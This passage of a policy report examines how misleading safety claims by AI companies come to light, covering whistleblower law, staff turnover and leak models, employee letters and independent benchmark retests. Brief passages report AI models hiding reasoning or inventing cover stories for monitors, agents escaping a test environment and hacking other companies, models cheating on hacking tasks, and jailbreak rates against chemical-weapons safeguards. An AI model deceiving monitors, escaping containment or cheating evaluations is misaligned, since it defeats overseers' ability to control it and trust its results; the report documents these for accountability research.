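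ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that the moral responsibility the law places on employees to report risks far exceeds the legal responsibility it places on companies.

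*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on topics including broader incident reporting and mandatory independent verification. The recommendations were due on November 16.

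### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois also regulate frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An employee in New York would depend less on the exact wording of such a law than an employee in California would. LawAI explains that New York's general whistleblower statute covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. A researcher there would therefore have a good case if the system card hid a real danger, whether or not the RAISE Act forbade the misleading statement. The case would be weaker if the card only exaggerated how thoroughly the company had tested a model that turned out to be harmless.

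Of these laws, only European law explicitly allows some insiders to go to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the EU AI Act, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, and the European Commission's AI Office has a tool for reporting them. The European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarizes the directive's terms, which protect current and former employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and shareholders. They may also protect an insider who goes public if a company or authority has received a report and failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

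Under these rules, a researcher in Paris could report a misleading system card internally, wait for the legal deadline to pass and then give the evidence to a newspaper. The public would be much more likely to learn that the card was misleading than if the researcher worked in San Francisco. But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so the researcher would have to connect the system card to a duty under the AI Act. OpenAI's appendix helps by protecting good-faith reports even when it is uncertain how the law applies. An employee with a Californian contract probably gains little from these protections, even if the model is sold in Europe.

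A bipartisan group of US senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect employees who report security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would therefore probably protect staff who reported the hypothetical company that hid its cyberattack results, while SB 53 might not. It would also make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold consider this important because other companies still proposed similar agreements after OpenAI changed its policy. They note that the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups.

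Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). SB 53 has since done part of what the bill would do by banning contracts that prevent safety staff from reporting to the Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI warns that "federal authority" might not include members of Congress.

### What Anthropic's stock-market listing adds

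Federal securities law protects a different set of reports, those about claims that may have misled investors. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud, even if they tell only a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act offers separate protection, but AIWI points out that under the Supreme Court's Digital Realty ruling, it covers only employees who have reported to the SEC.

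An employee who reports to the SEC may also earn a reward if the resulting penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and even its largest single fine would not exceed that amount. Employees could report to the SEC before the listing, because it can also act against private companies that deceive investors, as it did with Theranos. But the listing greatly increased the number of investors a false claim could harm, and therefore the likely size of any penalty.

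Those investors can also sue. Under Rule 10b-5 they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, and that it cost them money. The statement doesn't have to be in a securities filing, so a system card could count if it affected the stock price. Investors who sue over false statements in the registration documents don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Even a small fall in the stock price could lead to a large claim. If the discovery of a hidden safety problem took 1% off the value of the $81 billion of stock that Anthropic sold, the buyers would lose about $810 million, while California could fine the company at most $1 million per violation.

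Time limits weaken the threat of investor lawsuits when a secret lasts for years. Investors have at most three years from the offering to sue over the registration documents, and at most five years from the violation to sue under Rule 10b-5. If a listed company hid a safety failure for about five years, as long as OpenAI's exit terms stayed secret, many of the lawsuits could come too late.

Class actions usually follow a fall in the stock price, so they will mostly punish companies for false claims that someone else has already exposed.

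### What companies promise their staff

Employees who want to report a false claim internally have to rely partly on their company's own rules, which most developers keep private. OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. AIWI considered the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. Anthropic had published a policy for reporting violations of its safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing comparable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a collection of companies' own questionnaire answers, xAI and Anthropic each said they had a non-public policy, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

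OpenAI's reporting policy covers contractors as well as employees and includes an anonymous hotline. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It also tells staff that they may report to outside authorities, including Congress, without informing the company first.

How OpenAI handles a report depends on how it classifies the problem. If the researcher reports that a misleading system card broke the law, OpenAI treats this as potential misconduct and investigates credible allegations using documents and interviews. If it classifies the same complaint as an "AI safety concern", the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this check is not a formal investigation, so reviewers could conclude that senior managers had properly considered the system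 card's wording and never decide whether it was true.

The policy also lists leaking to the media as misconduct, and taking documents from the company's computer systems as theft unless the law protects it. An employee who uses company documents to convince a reporter therefore risks dismissal, even though OpenAI no longer threatens to take away vested equity.

AIWI found that the new policy fully or partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations it had made about the old one. The policy omitted several things that SB 53 requires of large developers, such as monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly reports to directors. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do these things without putting them in the policy. AIWI also questions whether the promise not to retaliate gives employees any enforceable protection beyond what the law already requires, and how independent the compliance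 team is from executives.

Even a good reporting channel helps little if employees don't know about it or don't trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. In an anonymous survey, one employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. Another felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organization may be unusually distrustful, so these answers show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

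SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but it doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying to identify the people who use it. LawAI adds that companies could often work out who made a report, especially if only a few safety staff may use the channel. The law also doesn't guarantee anonymity for reports to officials. Employees can use the internal channel if they report in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. An employee who can't show reasonable cause therefore has no claim under SB 53 if the company discovers their identity and punishes them.

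Companies could show whether their whistleblowing systems work by publishing how many reports they receive, how they respond and how many whistleblowers later leave. AIWI found that none of the six AI developers it rated did so. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms, 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing.

An effective internal channel can also make exposure less likely. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. It found that firms with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. These firms may have fixed problems early, or honest firms may encourage more reports.

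### How insiders have used the channels

Insiders at AI companies have mostly gone to journalists. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases of whistleblowing over AI safety and published 22, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. Several of the named cases came from other technology companies, such as Tesla and Facebook. All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside. All 16 anonymous cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, reached the public through the press. The collection can't be used to estimate how often insiders report to regulators, because it would not include reports that stayed confidential. Still, the public has often depended on insiders who went to the press, and American law does little to protect them when they do.

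As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalties under SB 53. This could mean that companies have complied, that nobody has reported them, or that investigations are still under way, since the law has been in force for less than a year. The Attorney General's first annual report may show whether employees have used their new rights, but it probably won't identify the companies they reported or the safety claims they disputed.

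## Staff turnover and leaks from AI companies

Insiders who have exposed AI companies have mostly done so through the press, and former employees can talk to reporters more freely than current ones. AI companies have many former employees; at OpenAI, for example, about a third of recruits leave within two years. But so far, current and former staff have told the public far more about their worries than about facts that contradict a company's statements.

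### How many people leave, and where they go

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies in August 2026. Zeki relies on public information, so its count may be too low. The count also leaves out managers and executives, who are more likely than most engineers to know how their company approved a release.

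The best figures on retention come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyzed LinkedIn profiles. The table combines them with Zeki's.

| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
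| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not reported |

People write their own LinkedIn profiles and sometimes get dates wrong. The retention figure for Meta covers the whole company, and SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI loses about 18% of its staff each year and Anthropic about 11%. Zeki's figures on hiring and growth imply similar rates, roughly 21% and 7%. If 20 people at OpenAI know that the company skipped a safety test, about seven of them will have left after two years. If only five people know, there is an 86% chance that at least one will have left by then, or 67% at Anthropic.

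Fast growth, by contrast, adds potential leakers only for practices that continue, because new recruits have to learn about those. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had only 300 employees and OpenAI 770 a few years ago. If Anthropic's technical staff has kept growing by 152% a year, at least 60% of them joined within the past year, and at most 16% were there two years ago. The rest weren't there to see how the company tested a model in 2024.

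Most people who leave AI companies join a competitor. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic therefore employs many people who know how its rivals work, but few people at those rivals know Anthropic well enough to recognize a false claim about its internal practices.

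### What former employees can still lose

A company can no longer fire employees who have left or take them off a project, and former colleagues end up in different places. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. If a team of that size knew about a misleading test result, then with similar turnover the company would soon have little power over almost half of them.

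But people who leave are still bound by their confidentiality agreements, and they often own a lot of stock. OpenAI has let new employees earn their shares faster and has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Faster vesting means employees give up less money by quitting, but it does less to encourage leaks, because they still own shares that could lose value in a scandal.

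Researchers also have good reason to leave quietly because they may later want a job at another AI company or at the one they left. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict noncompete agreements as well as high pay to keep researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) recounts that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, announced her departure in the summer of 2026, and that The Information reported within days that she was rejoining OpenAI.

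A company that hires someone with damaging information about a rival could use it. But its own former employees work elsewhere and may have damaging information about it, and it could be sued over trade secrets. It seems more likely that companies learn a good deal about each other's failings and keep quiet.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have collapsed. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it has leaked by time t is approximately

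L(t) = 1 − e^(−Npt)

This is the hazard formula d(t) = c(1 − e^(−λt)) with λ = Np and c = 1, so it assumes that every secret eventually comes out. Grimes's published version uses 1 − (1 − p)^N in place of Np. The two are almost equal when Np is small, but his version limits expected leaks to one a year, however many people know the secret, whereas Np keeps growing with N.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. He assumed that each had a 50% chance of leaking by the time it did, and solved for p.

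| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's (NSA) collection of internet data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The arithmetic is right. For the NSA, Npt must equal 0.69 to give a 50% chance of exposure. Dividing 0.69 by 30,000 people and six years gives a rate of 3.9 per million per person per year, or 4.09 with his exact formula. He then applied this rate, his lowest, to the moon landing and other supposed plots.

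At that rate, a secret that 200 people at an AI company know would have a 0.08% chance of leaking each year. The chance that it had leaked would reach 50% after about 850 years.

### Why the published rate does not fit AI companies

Grimes deliberately chose a low leak rate, p. He counted all 30,000 people at the NSA as if they knew about the program, though he acknowledged that far fewer did. If only 300 knew, p would be a hundred times higher. Overcounting made sense because he wanted to show that conspirators would fail even under assumptions that favored them. But anyone who uses the same figure to predict how long a company can hide something will conclude that secrets are much safer than they are.

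Other problems bias the estimate upward. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Grimes conceded that this might make p too high, but thought his overcounting more than offset it. Hagen also disputes the 25 years Grimes used for the Tuskegee study. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin had become available, but doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Using the full 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate to 2.6 per million, below the figure that Grimes treated as the minimum.

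Hagen's best objection is that a leak often exposes nothing. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported this and Congress took an interest, but little happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm. The program was acknowledged only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden supplied documents. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst waited about ten years to be vindicated. So p in these cases measures how often people provide convincing proof, which is much rarer than talking.

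The three cases also come from government agencies, which differ from AI companies in ways that affect p. The government prosecuted Drake after he went to a newspaper, while an AI researcher who did the same is more likely to be sued and lose their career than to be prosecuted.

OpenAI's exit agreements, which more than 500 people kept secret for about five years, give a rough estimate from inside the industry. Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 280 per million people per year, nearly 70 times his preferred figure and close to his figure for the FBI. The true rate was probably higher, because the number of people who knew grew over time and was well below 500 for most of those years. But this estimate rests on a single case, in which the secret came out.

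The formula is more useful for showing how much the number of people matters. The table gives the chance of a leak within two years at Grimes's rate, at the FBI rate, and at an invented rate of 0.5% a year for a workforce much more willing to talk.

| Leak rate per person | 10 people know | 200 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 per million a year | 0.008% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 245 per million a year | 0.5% | 9% | 39% |
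| 0.5% a year | 10% | 86% | Over 99% |

At any of these rates, ten people are fairly likely to keep a secret for two years. Whether a thousand people can keep one depends almost entirely on p, which nobody has measured for AI companies. The philosopher Ross writes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that Grimes's argument cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need to recruit anyone else. Many misleading safety claims would be of this kind. For example, once a few managers have decided to leave a test result out of a system card, nobody else has to take part.

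N should also include people who had no part in the deception but could come across it. Hagen discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that none of Grimes's secrets came out through a conspirator. Snowden, Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, all worked for or with the institution and discovered what others were doing. At an AI company, this might be an engineer who maintains the test software and notices that nobody ran the tests.

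Turnover makes p change over time. Suppose 20 people at OpenAI know a secret, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking it while employed there and a 1.5% chance per year after leaving. If nobody left, the chance of a leak would be 18% after two years and 39% after five. If people left as often as SignalFire found, it would be 24% after two years and 58% after five. Departures therefore raise the chance of a leak most for old secrets, provided that former employees still have proof. Many won't, because they lost access to the company's files when they left.

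### How companies limit who knows

OpenAI has deliberately reduced N. After accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to build its own, OpenAI tightened security with biometric access controls and a practice called "information tenting", according to Financial Times reporting summarized by The Decoder. Employees can see only the projects they are specifically cleared for. When OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system separates even senior staff on different projects, and that it has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

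The company has good reasons to restrict access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so outsiders who care about safety should want strict access controls too. But the same controls make false claims harder to expose. If each person who knows a claim is false has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking, cutting their number from 200 to 20 lowers the two-year chance of a leak from 86% to 18%. A smaller group also makes it easier to identify whoever leaked. If that halves each person's chance of leaking, the two-year chance falls to about 10%.

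Tenting can also split up the evidence. One team might know that a model gave worrying answers in a test, while another knows that the company released it unchanged. Each team could have a hundred members, yet only three or four people might know both facts. For a claim that the company fixed every problem before release, N should count only those three or four.

Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. The new rules made it harder to publish work that could reveal weaknesses in DeepMind's products, though the company said it remained committed to publishing research. Researchers who could once have reported a weakness in an approved paper may now have to leak it or keep quiet.

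### What staff have told the public

Many employees are willing to speak when their employer doesn't mind. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 people at companies building frontier models published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the letter asked the U.S. government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. By early August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026). Signing took little courage at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the initial signatories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), or at OpenAI, which supported the idea in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

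Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes the letter as support for Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon. The signatories wanted to influence their employers' decisions and did not accuse them of lying. The 2024 letter on a "right to warn" was closer to the subject of false claims, but its signatories asked for permission to disclose risks and did not disclose any in the letter.

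On November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

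Most of this is opinion, and it largely matches what the companies' leaders say in public. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research had written on X that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

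The article's most important factual claim is that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a company had denied this, the claim could expose a misrepresentation. But the article doesn't name a model, describe a test or cite a document, so a reader can't match the claim to a statement by either company. A regulator could still usefully ask the companies whether the claim is true.

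The table compares these episodes with the leak of OpenAI's exit papers and with interviews that five current and former DeepMind employees gave to Nolan.

| Episode | Who spoke | What the public learned | Did it disprove a specific claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers, 2024 | A former employee, and whoever leaked the documents | Executives had signed papers that put former staff's shares at risk | It gave strong evidence against Sam Altman's account |
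| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | Current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind | They wanted more freedom to disclose risks | No |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI | They opposed certain military uses | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | More than 1,300 staff at frontier developers | They wanted tools to slow AI development | No |
| DeepMind interviews, 2026 | Five current and former employees | Morale was falling, and rivals offered more money | No |
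| Axios report, 2026 | More than two dozen sources | Many staff feared the unreleased models | No |

Only the exit papers contradicted something an executive had said, and they concerned employment terms, not the safety of a model. These episodes are prominent but not a representative sample, so the true share of leaks that disprove a claim could be higher or lower. Information about staff and company plans also seems to reach reporters easily. The press learned of Weng's return to OpenAI within days, and it also learned of both companies' secrecy measures.

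Opinions probably come out more often because they are safer to share. A reporter can print a worry that thousands of people may hold without identifying anyone, whereas a specific test result might point to one of ten people. An employee also doesn't have to copy any files to share a worry. Companies also disclose some damaging facts before anyone leaks them. For example, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

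Leaked worries can still change how much one should trust a company's claim. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's assurance about its internal models is false. If it is false, there is an 80% chance that staff would voice fears like those in the Axios report. If it is true, the chance is 50%, since safety researchers worry even at careful companies. After such a report, the chance that the assurance is false rises to 29%. It would stay at 20% if staff were equally likely to voice these fears in both cases.

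## Claims that outsiders can check: released models and published promises

Outsiders can check a company's claims about a released model without a leak, by running the same test on the same model and comparing scores. They can also see whether a company has published a document it promised. Several misleading claims about released models have been exposed within days, but only where someone could repeat the test. Promises have been harder to check, because many are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has broken them.

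### Meta's leaderboard entry

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models by these votes, and companies can enter unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. The site didn't require Meta to publish or identify any of them. Picking the variant with the highest score can inflate the result even when each variant is tested fairly. If 27 variants are equally good and each one's score has a random error of about 10 points, the top score will be about 20 points too high on average.

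On April 5, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put Maverick in second place. The announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Meta had not released that version.

By April 7, testers had noticed that Maverick behaved quite differently on LMArena than elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The researcher Nathan Lambert found the explanation in Meta's own announcement, which said that the model on LMArena was an experimental version. He called the results "fake" in Interconnects' *Llama 4*. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting up the models, and denied that Meta had trained them on test questions. He did not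 address the experimental version. AI News reports that Meta later described it as "optimized for conversationality" and said it often tries several variants.

On April 8, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the questions and answers. The experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis. LMArena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). By April 12, the site had also ranked the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

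The substitution was therefore exposed after two days, and how much difference it made became clear five days later. An admission from inside the company took nine months. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. This is the best evidence that Meta meant to mislead, though LeCun may not have seen it firsthand. He has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

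Meta's claim was a half-truth, and the announcement contained a clue to that. Testers would probably have caught it anyway, because they could download Maverick and see that it didn't behave like the model on the leaderboard.

### How quickly outsiders retest new models

A claim about an unreleased model can last longer. In December 2024 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that its new o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. No other model solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, tested it and got about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the version Chen described probably used more computing power than the one on sale. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, so the gap doesn't prove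 that it lied.

The headline figure stood for about four months, and outsiders couldn't use the model for almost all of that time. In the hazard formula, λ was close to zero until the release and then very high. A company that exaggerates what an unreleased model can do should expect outsiders to check the claim soon after release, unless it never releases the model.

Llama 4 and o3 became news because retests didn't match the companies' claims. Epoch AI also made a comparison that wasn't limited to cases that became news. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own result. None of the eight pairs of scores differed significantly. Even Llama 4 Maverick, with a published score of 69.8%, scored 67% in Epoch AI's test. One of the published scores came from a third party,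 and the other seven were on average 1.1 percentage points higher than Epoch AI's, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

So companies seem to report scores on well-known public tests fairly accurately. But the comparison covers only one benchmark, and developers know that outsiders will rerun it. Epoch AI's results also have a standard error of two to three points, so it could have missed an exaggeration of four or five points in any single score.

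Outsiders who retest models also make mistakes. Two days after Meta released Llama 4, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the Scout model 36 points on its index of general ability. Within days it raised the score to 43, after it began accepting multiple-choice answers in another format. Anyone who had used the first score to accuse Meta of exaggeration would have been partly wrong.

Independent testing has since spread from general ability to safety. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026, has results for 78 models on up to 17 benchmarks. These measure, for example, how well a model's safeguards resist requests for help with chemical weapons, and how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The newest reports cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released about two weeks before the tracker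 opened. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them. This prevents companies from exploiting advance knowledge of the test, as Volkswagen did, but it also makes Gray Swan's results harder to check.

Individual attempts to get around the chemical weapons safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them against Astra would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures can quickly disprove a claim that a model always refuses, but a developer could still truthfully say that its model "usually" refuses.

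### Scores that outsiders cannot repeat

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and put it back up later that afternoon. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and reported the next evening, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, that several scores had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, had fallen from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. A mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then risen to 83%. Some of the changes made Anthropic's models look better.

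OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. That is plausible for a score near 80%, but an error of a few points could nearly double a hallucination rate of 4.2% or bring it close to zero.

It took about a day to expose the changes, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell which hallucination rate was right, because the company had used its own benchmark. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the benchmark and left out even the number of questions. Artificial Analysis measured a 51% hallucination rate for Astra, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That doesn't disprove OpenAI's figure, because the two tests use different questions and probably count different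 things.

A dated list of changes would have made the archived copies unnecessary. OpenAI (2026) keeps such a list for Astra's system card, and noted there on September 22 that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations.

Another Astra score was easy to check, but many people still made the wrong comparison. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The foundation published both results on launch day, but news coverage compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model had scored with the standard harness. TNW later admitted that it had made this comparison. With the standard harness, the score had risen from 7.8%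 to 62.7%.

Outsiders who repeat a company's test may also repeat its flaws. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked the records of each run. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but in 37% of these passes they had cheated, for instance by looking up a published solution. They passed without cheating only 26% of the time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had reported a pass rate of nearly 100% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, without checking for cheating. Kouremetis doesn't show that this figure was wrong, but an outsider who reran the benchmark and looked only at the final score could have reproduced any error in it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also warns that cheating can make evaluations overstate what a model can do.

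### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers at first, and the whole team settled the rest.

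The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies got no credit for anything they did without publishing evidence, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its word. The table shows how much outsiders could tell about each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score | How well outsiders could judge it |
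|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | 92% | Well, but many companies passed because they make neither |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and safety | 64% | Well, because publishing was the promise |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Poorly, because goals such as "protect children" are so broad |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Poorly, because companies share it privately |
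| Attack their own models to find flaws | 35% | Only if the company described its tests |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Poorly, because nobody said how much help was enough |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Well, because companies have to advertise rewards |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | Poorly, because details could help thieves |

The paper gives two averages for the last commitment because its text lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among the companies that scored zero, but its detailed results give Palantir full marks.

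Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish what they had done, so a missing document is evidence that a company broke its promise. All 16 companies had described what their main model could do, but only five had published safety evaluations of it. Companies seem more likely to keep a promise to publish when publishing also helps them sell the product.

Some companies also made doubtful claims about their compliance. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond what was public. Salesforce pointed to a program that rewards people for finding security flaws, without saying that the program covered its AI systems. Anyone could have checked these claims against the text of the commitments.

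It still took about two years for anyone to make a full comparison. MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven companies about their progress after one year, and six had replied, but it did not score the companies. The evidence was what the companies had or hadn't published on their websites, and somebody had to read hundreds of documents to put it together. A new model gets attention much sooner because customers want to know how good it is.

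### Late and missing system cards

Anyone can see on release day whether a system card is missing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never published a card, saying the model was not a frontier one. Reporters and researchers noticed all three gaps quickly.

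It was harder to show that any of these companies had broken a promise. Google had called its release experimental and said that the card would follow. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the most advanced ones at the time, so OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 fell outside them. Since January 2026, a late report on a new frontier model could also violate California law, which gives companies more reason to publish on time or to argue that a model isn't new.

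### Frameworks too vague to break

Safety frameworks contain more detailed promises, but it is still hard to hold a company to most of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

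These grades measure what a framework says. A company may test its models carefully despite having a poor framework, or ignore a good one. The grades matter here because a vague framework gives outsiders nothing definite to compare with the company's behavior. All 12 developers scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many of their thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable". Most also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which lets them skip those steps without breaking a promise.

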